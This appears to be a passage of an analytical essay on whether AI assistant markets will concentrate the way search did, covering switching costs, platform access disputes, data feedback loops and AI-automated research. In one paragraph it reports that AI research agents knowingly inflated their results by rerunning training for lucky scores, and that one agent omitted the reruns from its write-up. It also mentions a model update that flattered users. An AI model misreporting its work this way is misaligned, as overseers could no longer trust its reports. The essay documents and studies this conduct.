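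This makes the market look less contested than Mehta's description suggests. But Graphite estimates that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, while Claude and Gemini were gaining. ChatGPT then started growing again. Coding also looks more contested when treated as a separate market. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 39% of people who used AI for coding, Claude for 33% and Gemini for 15%, which puts the index between 2,800 and 3,000. Programmers may be quicker than other people to notice when a competitor's product improves.

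### What ties people to an assistant

Many people use several assistants, which makes switching easier because they already know an alternative. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried more than one. However, only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. This figure is more useful because an app that someone opened once and forgot puts little pressure on ChatGPT.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a more technical group, found that 170 active users had an average of 2.83 assistants each. It attributes this to low switching costs. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 came from ChatGPT. The sample is small and leans toward people who enjoy trying new software. Claude users with more assistants also tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Some may have been looking for a replacement, in which case they could later settle on one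 product.

Switching search engines takes a few minutes in a settings menu, and the user loses very little. Someone who switches AI assistants can lose much more. The most familiar example is memory, the stored facts and past conversations an assistant uses to tailor its answers. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several models, one participant preferred to keep discussing his hobbies with Gemini because another model would have to learn about him from scratch. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," he said, whereas Claude "would just think I'm a weirdo." Other participants moved work freely between products, for instance drafting an essay in ChatGPT and polishing it in Claude.

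Memory may lock people in less than it seems to. Anyone can ask an assistant to write down what it knows about them and paste the result into a competitor's product, and the competitor has an incentive to make this easy. Moving years of conversations and files is much harder. Memory also favors whichever assistant a person uses most, which at present is usually ChatGPT rather than the one that came with their phone.

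People may also fail to switch because they don't know what they are missing, as happened with Bing. Of the people in Zou's survey who knew about Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That gap is 35 points, while ChatGPT's was 24. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. But some of the gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trusted, and unlike the search experiment, the survey didn't assign people a product at random.

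Connected accounts and permission to act could matter more than memory. An assistant can answer questions with only a text box, but to reorganize a calendar or reply to a message it needs access to the calendar and messages, and often to other apps on the device. OpenAI has described its goal as a "super assistant" that can help with any task. Google and Microsoft already run many people's email and calendars, and Apple and Google decide what phone software may do.

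An operating system's developer can also give its own assistant abilities that it withholds from others. Users can replace a default in a minute, but they can't remove this kind of restriction by changing a setting. In 2025, for example, AICore, the Android component that runs AI models on the phone itself, supported only Google's Gemini Nano, according to testimony at the remedies hearing. That did not keep other developers' assistants off phones, because they could still run in the cloud, as the Gemini app itself did. A similar restriction on reading the screen or operating other apps would be much more serious.

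Workplace contracts also bind people, because the employer chooses the assistant. Among Copilot users in Zou's survey, 20% had a paid plan from work or school and 8% paid for one themselves. Among ChatGPT users, 7% had a work or school plan and 25% paid personally. An employee usually can't move a company's files and permissions to another assistant, even a much better one. But companies review these contracts at renewal, and the reviewers are paid to compare products. Inattention did much to protect Google's search engine, but it should matter less here than the difficulty of moving.

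### Disputes over iPhones and WhatsApp

xAI and its sister company X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. They objected to Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system and asked for billions of dollars. Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement had never been exclusive. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple while continuing their monopolization claims against OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. The court has since refused to let OpenAI see the settlement, ruling that it isn't relevant to the remaining claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

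No court has decided whether Apple's ChatGPT deal harmed competition. The comparison with Google's Safari contract looks weak on the available evidence. That contract closed a large part of the search market to rivals, whereas most people seem to reach ChatGPT through its own app and website, and it had its lead before Apple got involved. An exclusive arrangement might still have made it harder for a newcomer like Grok to reach iPhone owners who had never chosen an assistant.

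The disputes over WhatsApp concern access more than defaults. Meta provides an interface that lets businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, and AI developers had used it to offer their assistants inside the app. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to the app. According to the legal blogger escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority widened the case and imposed interim measures (temporary orders that apply during an investigation).

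The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Meta let the assistants back in for a fee on March 4, 2026, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This was only the second time it had used interim measures under its current rules. The order came less than eight months after the ban, whereas the US search case took nearly four years to reach a liability ruling.

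Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee gave assistants meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or for at most three years. Europe's digital markets law also lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission has not yet designated one.

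So far the Commission has found only that Meta appears at first sight to have broken the law. To win the main case, it will have to show that competing assistants can't do without access to WhatsApp and that losing it would eliminate effective competition, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. ChatGPT's success makes it hard to show that access is indispensable, since ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people mainly through its own website and app. The Commission's best answer is probably that smaller companies can't count on doing the same. An unknown European startup lacks a famous name to draw people to its website, but on WhatsApp it could reach people who already have the app open.

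## How users' searches made the leading search engine better

Default placements brought Google both revenue and queries, and the queries helped it improve its search results. If most people who type a certain phrase skip the first three results and click the fourth, the fourth probably belongs at the top. A company with more users can make more of these corrections. When the corrections attract more users, who supply more data, they create a data feedback loop.

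The second premise of the argument from search to AI is that such a loop keeps the leader ahead. In search, the evidence that data improved the product is good, but the evidence that these improvements then brought in many more users is much weaker.

### How the loop differs from other advantages of size

The data feedback loop differs from ordinary economies of scale, which come from costs. Copying and organizing the web costs roughly the same whether a million people search it or a billion, so a large search engine spends less per search. The loop also differs from direct network effects. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone whose friends don't have it, however well it works.

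One person's use of Google helps other users only if Google records what that person did and changes its results in response. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) says that economists also call this a "learning by doing" network effect, and that it is very common in search. It is also the easiest of these advantages for a court to redistribute, because Google can give a rival a copy of its data, which it can't do with its users.

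Search might have become concentrated even if users' searches had not improved the leading search engine. *The Web economy* (2011) describes a model by the economist Rufus Pollock in which search engines have high fixed costs and low costs per search. The model assumes that searching is free, so search engines compete only on quality, and that all users have the same tastes. The best search engine therefore tends to attract everyone. The model predicts a single dominant company that invests less in quality than would be best for society. So Google's 89% share is not in itself evidence that user data kept it ahead.

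### What Google learns from one search

Suppose someone in Duluth, Minnesota, types "canoe repair open Sunday" into a phone. Google records the words, the kind of device, and an IP address that gives a rough location. The person ignores the first two results, clicks the third, and doesn't return to try another. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google uses this kind of data at every step of the search process.

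The process starts with crawling, in which software visits web pages and copies them. Google can't revisit every page every hour, so it uses queries to decide which sites to crawl and how often. If people often search for canoe repair on Sundays, Google has reason to keep a recent copy of the page that lists a repair shop's opening hours. Queries also help Google decide which pages to keep in its index, the organized store of copied pages, so that the index covers the range of subjects people ask about.

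Google then uses those clicks to rank results. One of its core ranking models, NavBoost, runs on 13 months of clicks and queries. If enough people in Duluth choose the third result for a query, Google can move it to the top for the next person nearby who types the same words. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft testified that when people have already clicked and read certain results for a query, a search engine can memorize which ones were good. Google also considers whether a query came from a phone, since people on phones are more often looking for somewhere to go.

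Google also uses its traffic to test new features on some of its users. A company with more queries can run more tests at once and detect smaller improvements. In an internal presentation, Google described the exchange with its users as "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back."

### The size of Google's lead

The court uses "scale" to mean the volume of queries a search engine receives and the data that come with them. It found that people entered nine times more queries on Google than on all its rivals combined, and 19 times more on mobile devices. The 13 months of data behind Google's NavBoost were equivalent to more than 17.5 years of Bing's data.

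Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, presented an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

Most of this difference follows from Google's larger volume of searches, though Judge Mehta took it as a sign that Google's data were also extraordinarily broad. If people had searched for each phrase once, and Google had handled 15 of every 16 searches, 94% of the phrases would have appeared only in Google's data. The analysis also gives a phrase typed once the same weight as "weather." According to a Google document, rare queries make up 90% of distinct queries but only about a third of searches. Bing therefore had data on a much larger share of what people search for than one might infer from the 93% figure.

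Google's lead should nevertheless matter most for rare queries. Any search engine can work out what someone typing "facebook" wants. But a phrase that people enter 80 times a year on Google might come up only five times on Bing, which leaves Bing with few clicks to learn from. Together, these rare queries, known as the long tail, make up a large share of searches. In Bing's records for 2021 and 2022, more than 38.7% of searches were for phrases that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

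Local queries tend to be rare because location divides them up. The right results for "best restaurants near me" differ by neighborhood, while those for "President of the United States" are the same everywhere. Fresh queries, which concern recent events, pose a similar problem because old clicks can mislead. Someone who searches for "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September. When people suddenly ask why the flags at the White House are at half-staff, the search engine with the most users will be the first to collect enough clicks to show which pages answer the question.

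Witnesses from Microsoft and DuckDuckGo said that their search engines struggled with rare queries. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's founder, testified that most of the queries it receives are relatively new to it. Both companies stood to gain from a ruling that data mattered, but a 2021 study by Apple supports their testimony. Apple found that Google's results were more relevant than Bing's at all but one of the search access points it tested, and that Google's lead was particularly large on rare queries.

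Failing on rare queries may also hurt a search engine out of proportion to their number. Apple's John Giannandrea testified that people become suspicious of one when it can't find something they know exists.

### When a data loop tips a market

Allcott and colleagues describe the loop with two equations. In the first, each search engine's share of searches depends on its quality, people's beliefs about that quality, and any payments for using it. In the second, quality depends on share, because share determines how much data the company has. The market is in equilibrium when the same shares and qualities satisfy both equations.

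A simplified version with two companies shows when the loop gets out of control. Let L be the logarithm of the leader's searches divided by the rival's. It is zero when the two companies are level, and every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount. The two relationships are then:

quality gap = A + b × L

L = k × quality gap

A is the part of the leader's quality advantage that doesn't come from user data, such as better engineering. The number b is how much quality a company gains from having proportionally more data than its rival, and k is how strongly users respond to a difference in quality. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

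L = kA ÷ (1 − kb)

The product kb is the strength of the loop. If it is 0.1, the extra data from a lead add a tenth to that lead, that tenth then adds a hundredth of the original lead, and the additions soon become too small to matter. The table shows what happens to a leader that would have 75% of searches without help from user data.

| Strength of the loop (kb) | Leader's share of searches |
|---|---|
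| 0 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 75.2% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 or more | The market tips to one company |

Once kb reaches 1, each round of improvement brings in at least as many new users as the last, and no stable division of the market is possible. Above 1, a worse search engine with a big enough head start can win, because it gathers data so much faster that its better rival never catches up. A company that bought an early lead with exclusive contracts could then keep the market even after letting the contracts lapse.

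If the value is below 1, market shares eventually settle at the same levels wherever they started, so a head start fades. Google's contracts could still have protected its head start while they lasted, because they kept bringing it users who had not chosen it for its quality. Its data advantage should shrink after the contracts end, though perhaps slowly.

Diminishing returns to data don't necessarily prevent tipping. In this model, a company learns much less from the thousandth click on a result than from the tenth. But having nine times as much data as a rival gives the leader the same advantage whether the rival has a million queries or a billion, so a growing rival stays at a disadvantage unless it grows faster than the leader. If extra data stop helping beyond some point, however, a smaller company only needs enough data to reach that point to eliminate the leader's advantage.

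Google has long taken roughly this view. Hal Varian, then its chief economist, argued in 2015 that the benefits of additional search data run out quickly. Mehta, however, found that the point at which returns diminish "is far from established," and that data keep some value even beyond it. He also recognized that language models had reduced search engines' need for user data, but saw no evidence that they had replaced that data.

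### How much the extra data are worth

The value of search data is hard to measure because common queries are usually easy to answer. A search engine has enormous amounts of data on "facebook.com" and gives good answers to it, but not because of the data. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by following 43,991 phrases that were new to Bing and comparing the quality of each phrase's results as searches accumulated. They measured quality by the click-through rate, defined here as the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

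The comparison could still mislead if the people searching changed over time. People who look up a news story on the first day may want to read about it, while later searchers may only want to check a date, which they can do without clicking. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. Click-through rates tended to rise after Bing switched the top result, which suggests it was learning which pages were more useful.

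They found that each doubling of searches for a phrase raised its click-through rate by a nearly constant amount, which works out at around half a percentage point. They estimate that Bing's overall click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data.

Allcott and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies, which found effects of similar size. He et al. (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, or 0.75 points per doubling. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the five-thousandth, or 0.2 to 0.4 points per doubling. More data still appear to help after the first few hundred searches, but the gains are modest, given that Google's lead over Bing is only about four doublings.

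The Bing estimate may be too low because it leaves out improvements to the design of the results page, and so misses some of what Google learns from experiments. It may also be too high. Few new phrases ever become popular, so the researchers had to assume that the same pattern holds for queries with millions of searches. If more data stops improving results for those queries, Google's data would help Bing even less than estimated.

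### Whether better results attract users

The feedback loop also depends on people using a search engine more when its results improve. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, later use of Bing was 3.4 percentage points lower among people who saw its results in reverse order than among people who saw the normal order. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. Even a 9-point drop would be a small response to putting the worst link at the top of every page.

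One possible reason is that people rarely see what they are missing. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* argues that even careful users may not notice when a search ranking gets worse. This is a serious problem for Pollock's model, in which everyone moves to the best search engine, and it implies that k is small.

The researchers then simulated what would happen on US desktops if Google had to share its click and query data with Bing. Google's share stayed at 88.9%, because most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved. Even in the simulation with fully attentive and informed users, sharing data reduced Google's share only from 75.7% to 75.6%. Feedback from data enlarged the effects of other changes, such as a new default, by only about 1%, which corresponds to a kb of roughly 0.01 in the simplified model. The effects stayed small even when the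 researchers assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed. They call this part of their work speculative, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the market to tip.

Mehta considered this evidence when he ordered Google to share some of its data. He cited the study as predicting that sharing would shift roughly one percent of the market, though in the January 2026 version, 1% is the amount by which sharing enlarges other effects. He gave the study limited weight because it covered only desktop, where Bing is the default on Edge and is comparable in quality to Google. Bing has more to gain on mobile, where its quality is far worse and it has 1.3% of queries to Google's 94.9%.

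This is a fair objection, but it probably doesn't change the result much. Google's lead is about 73 to 1 on mobile devices and 8 to 1 in the desktop simulation. If each doubling of data is worth the same amount on both, closing the mobile gap would improve Bing's results about twice as much, which is still a small effect. Data sharing would have a large effect only if phone users cared much more about quality, or if each doubling were worth much more on phones. The second is plausible because phone users make more local queries, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the study. Mehta also expected search engines smaller than Bing to benefit more, and the study didn't cover them.

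The testimony from smaller search engines seems to conflict with the experiment. Microsoft's Michael Schechter said that the quality of people's experience essentially determines whether they stay, yet Google's own research suggested that worse results would cost it little. Both could be right, because the two companies' users differ in what they know about the alternative. Bing users who were paid to try Google learned little that they didn't already know, unlike the Google users who tried Bing. Because dissatisfied Bing users already know about Google, poor results can drive people away from a small search engine even though better results attract few new users. The court described rivals as stuck in place or caught in "a downward spiral of scale and revenue."

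Microsoft's agreement to supply Yahoo's search results offers a rough test outside the experiment, since it gave Bing many more queries to learn from. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) reports that Bing's scores for the precision of its results rose afterward. Microsoft was also spending heavily on Bing, so the extra queries may not have been the only cause. But the improvement did not start a cycle in which better results attracted more users and their searches improved the results further, and Google's share kept rising during the 2010s. The plaintiffs replied that a rival could not be expected to grow this way while exclusive contracts kept rivals from accumulating users. That is reasonable, but it means they could show the full cycle only for Google, which also had the contracts.

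Data may have helped Google more through advertising, which these estimates leave out. A search engine needs to know which rare queries come from people who want to buy something. Weinberg testified that DuckDuckGo often shows ads on rare queries when it shouldn't, and that people get very angry when ads get in the way of a particular site they are trying to reach. With more data, a company can place ads where people will tolerate and click them, so it earns more from each search and can outbid rivals for default placements. Google's advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, and the court found that Google used its advertising profits to secure the next round of exclusive contracts.

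## Whether user data and AI-driven research keep the leading AI developers ahead

AI developers could benefit from cycles like those that helped Google in search. People's conversations with an assistant might help its developer train a better one, and their subscriptions help pay for the computing power for that training.

AI systems now do part of the research that goes into building their successors, so the developer with the best model may also be able to improve it fastest. This cycle has no real counterpart in search.

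The second premise of the argument from search to AI covers only the user-data cycle. A developer could use either of the other two cycles to pull away from its competitors without learning anything from its users.

### Where user data enter a model

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to tasks such as answering questions or writing code, using examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems with known solutions.

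Competitors can collect much the same web pages for pre-training. Google may have some advantage because some publishers allow its crawler and block others. Microsoft and OpenAI witnesses gave some support for this, but Judge Mehta found little evidence that the practice was common.

User data are more useful in post-training, though they are harder to learn from than clicks on search results. If someone asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula and comes back to report an error, the developer can tell that the answer failed. If the person never comes back, the formula may have worked or they may have given up. Google can also combine thousands of clicks on the same result for the same query, but few people ask an assistant for help with the same spreadsheet.

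People also reward answers for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem.

A developer can learn more from records of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and fixing a bug. The developer can often see whether the corrected program ran and whether the programmer kept the change. In 2025 Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, used this kind of data to retrain a model that suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher.

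Cursor's method closely resembles Google's use of clicks and is probably the best example of a search-like data loop in AI. But the most valuable records often belong to businesses, which don't want a supplier learning from their code. OpenAI's policy has been to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but not on business customers' data by default. In 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's individual users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. These policies don't show how much the data helps the companies.

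### What search data did for Gemini

Google has more search data than anyone else, so it was well placed to find out whether that data improves a language model. The plaintiffs asked Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to make Google share the user data that went into training its generative models. Mehta called the evidence that such data mattered "sparse."

A Google witness testified that the company does not pre-train its base Gemini models on clicks and queries. The company had considered doing so but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost. Google had a reason to play down the value of data it might have to hand over, but witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't pre-train on such data either.

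Google uses some search data in post-training. Its search team adapts Gemini into a model called MAGIT, which writes AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and trains it partly on "Search data." The plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used, or what difference it made. They also didn't show that Google's larger volume of searches made its AI answers better than its competitors'. Judge Mehta therefore refused to make Google share this training data, although he ordered it to share other user data that it uses to rank search results.

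His finding makes it much less plausible that Google's lead in clicks turns directly into a lead in language models. But it is about data from a search engine, so it doesn't settle how useful an assistant's own conversations are.

Even within search, AI has reduced the amount of user data Google needs. RankEmbed, one of its newer ranking models, matches queries to pages by meaning, so it can find a good page that lacks some of the words in the query. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models, and it produced better results. It was particularly helpful on rare queries, where a large search engine's extra data should matter most. RankEmbed still learns from 70 days of search logs and from human raters' scores, so a smaller company would need some user data to copy the approach, though far less than before.

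### Training without users

Developers can also replace user data with synthetic data, which are examples that a model generates, such as programming problems with worked solutions. A developer can have a model write thousands of these, then discard the bad ones and train on the rest.

This works best when software can check the answers. For example, in January 2025 DeepSeek published a model called R1-Zero. The company gave a pre-trained model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without using human examples of how to reason or ratings from users. The model's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

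Automatic checking is much less useful for a condolence letter or advice about a difficult boss. Developers can pay people to judge such answers, but paid raters may not want what ordinary users want. A developer with hundreds of millions of users probably learns about tone, misunderstandings and common requests in ways that a small competitor can't. This could make its assistant more pleasant to use without making the underlying model more capable.

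ChatGPT's enormous share of use has not given OpenAI a growing lead in model quality, as it should have if conversations were as valuable as the argument from search suggests. Claude had a tiny share of the US assistant market at the end of 2024, yet Anthropic's models are now among the strongest in the world. Google also caught up from far behind. In September 2026 its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a combined index of model capabilities, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released a little over seven months earlier, had scored 30.

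The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic sells heavily to businesses and programmers, so it isn't short of usage in coding, and all three companies spend huge sums on training. Usage data might still put one of two otherwise equal companies ahead. But the data loop for general-purpose models looks weak, perhaps weaker than the one in search, which Allcott and colleagues estimated was far too weak to tip the market.

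### Whether revenue pays for the next model

The cycle between revenue and computing power is easier to see. A developer with more paying customers can buy more chips, train a larger model, and use it to attract more customers. Google's search revenue fed a similar cycle, except that Google spent much of the money paying Apple and phone makers to make its search engine the default.

An extra search costs Google very little and may bring in advertising money, whereas an extra conversation with an assistant uses a noticeable amount of computing power. Many people use ChatGPT without paying. A developer that gains millions of free users may therefore have less money for training until it finds a way to charge them or show them ads.

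Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted that AI revenues "don't sustain" current capital spending, according to The Next Web. He justified the spending by pointing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create better versions of themselves. He called this a "key part of the investment thesis," according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*.

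Customers are not yet the main source of money for the next generation of models. Google can draw on profits from search advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised vast amounts from investors. Existing wealth is a large advantage, but it creates a feedback loop only if the spending eventually pays for itself. According to Sekhon, that depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

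### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems do a lot of the work at the leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and more recently handed entire files to coding agents. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI can already automate "a major component of AI R&D," which speeds up everyone who works on it.

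OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor in its research organization, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June 2026, agents were doing less work than people. A researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use now goes through more than $7,000 worth of output a day at list prices, or about $1.75 million over a 250-day working year. Unlike OpenAI, a university laboratory would have to pay list prices for OpenAI's models.

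These figures measure the amount of work, and three days of an agent's work could produce anything from a breakthrough to nothing useful. A feedback loop depends on whether that work leads to better models sooner.

In October 2026, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

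On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to November 18.

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean a system that builds its own successor, which would make the two statements hard to reconcile, but it also covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. Google could benefit greatly from such help without the whole process getting much faster. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, and a lab planning to spend around $205 billion on infrastructure has reasons to sound optimistic. The safety report was also written by Google,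 but it deserves more weight because it was a more careful assessment.

### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

A developer could automate most of its coding and still speed up its research only a little, because coding is only part of the work. Researchers also have to choose a question, design an experiment, wait for the chips to run it, and work out whether the result is real. As some steps get faster, the slow ones take up a larger share of the time. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one.

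In any process with several steps, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. The table shows the overall speedup when AI makes part of the work ten times faster.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

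If coding takes a quarter of research time and needs so much human guidance that AI only doubles its speed, research as a whole becomes 14% faster. A gain that small would be hard to detect while the industry's budgets and staff numbers are also rising.

The table also shows why a weak effect today is limited reassurance. Going from 25% to 50% adds half a unit of speed, while going from 90% to 100% adds almost five. The loop could therefore strengthen quickly once AI can do the last few difficult tasks, if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments. This could happen sooner than the formula implies, because researchers may change their methods to rely more on whatever AI does cheaply.

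### A test of whether AI can invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the same research group tried to test the whole process. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. They asked two AI agents that had never seen the method to invent something that improved training by as much. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized AI chips and no internet access.

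Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers allowed for how much its approach slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from combining methods Sol already knew about. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and the records of their reasoning show they knew this would inflate the numbers. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. Anyone using these agents for real research would have to check everything, which would use up much of the time saved.

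The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, which made the task easier, but these models didn't fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial copy of it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the original paper, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

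This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2026 could not replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence about how much such models help one, because the agents worked alone. The researchers also picked a human method that had succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method fail. They tested only one invention, and the agents might have done better on another.

The result may not hold for long. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

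Agents already look more promising on narrower problems with a fixed score. Prime Intellect, for example, set agents to work on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They start from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. An agent can try hundreds of small changes to such a recipe and keep the ones that work, but deciding which contests are worth entering is a different kind of task.

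### What a lasting research lead would require

Even a large speed-up from AI-driven research wouldn't give one developer a lasting lead if its competitors had the same speed-up. To gain one, a developer would need a research system noticeably better than anything its competitors could build or rent, which probably means keeping the best version for itself.

Each gain would also have to keep leading to more, but research tends to get harder as people make the easier discoveries. If each improvement leads only to a smaller one, the process runs out, as with the data loop in search. If each leads to another at least as large, the leader keeps accelerating until something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back. Nobody has shown that AI research has reached the point where it can sustain this acceleration, and Google's October finding suggests that it had not.

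The leader's discoveries would also have to stay secret. Suppose two developers start level, but the leader makes as much progress each year as its closest competitor makes in 15 months. If nothing leaks, after four years the leader will be ahead by a year of the competitor's work. If every discovery reaches the competitor within six months, the competitor will never be more than six months behind, however fast the leader goes.

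But a competitor that stays six months behind the leader could still fall further behind in what its systems can do. If AI doubled the leader's pace of research, that competitor would lack as many discoveries as one that is a year behind today.

### How competitors catch up

Discoveries have spread quickly in AI so far, partly because researchers publish them. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. DeepSeek described how it trained R1-Zero, and other groups soon tried similar methods. A published method can now also reach competitors through their models' training data, as the newer models in Epoch AI's test illustrate. But the leading American developers publish much less than they used to. In 2023, OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4.

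When employees change companies, they bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a huge training run from collapsing. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

Hiring from the leader helped rivals less in search than it can in AI. Senior people left Google for Neeva and Apple, but they couldn't take its users or click data with them. A researcher who leaves an AI developer can't take its chips, but can take more of what a rival needs, because more of it is know-how.

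Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how far followers are behind the leading developers. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models when it came out in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A company's estimate of its own lag is likely to be flattering, but the best open-weight models still seem to be months rather than years behind. This lag is measured against the leaders' released models, so it leaves out anything they have kept internal.

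Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be far cheaper than working out independently how to produce answers that good. Many companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

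The extent to which distillation explains DeepSeek's progress is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and American developers have since accused several Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately include output from OpenAI's models when pre-training the model behind R1, though the web pages it used contained answers written by those models. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Zero improved its reasoning through automatically checked answers, not by copying another model's. But this doesn't show how much DeepSeek or others have gained from distillation since then.

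How long the leaders stay ahead depends partly on how their rivals catch up. If rivals rely mostly on distillation, which means training their models on the leaders' outputs, the leaders could widen the gap by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect those outputs. Blocking the accounts would achieve little if rivals owe more of their progress to published methods and skilled researchers.

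Withholding a model altogether protects it from distillation by outsiders, but it doesn't stop them from building something similar. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, but this gave it very little extra time ahead of its strongest competitor, OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 while Mythos was still being withheld. Transformer reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it appeared to be only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack.

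If AI-driven research becomes powerful enough to keep one developer ahead, it could concentrate AI more than user data concentrated search. Google's advantage depended on people continuing to search with Google, and a competitor could in principle win them over. A developer whose AI systems did most of its research could keep improving them without outside users, as long as it could pay for the computing power.

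## Control of search indexes, computing power and capital

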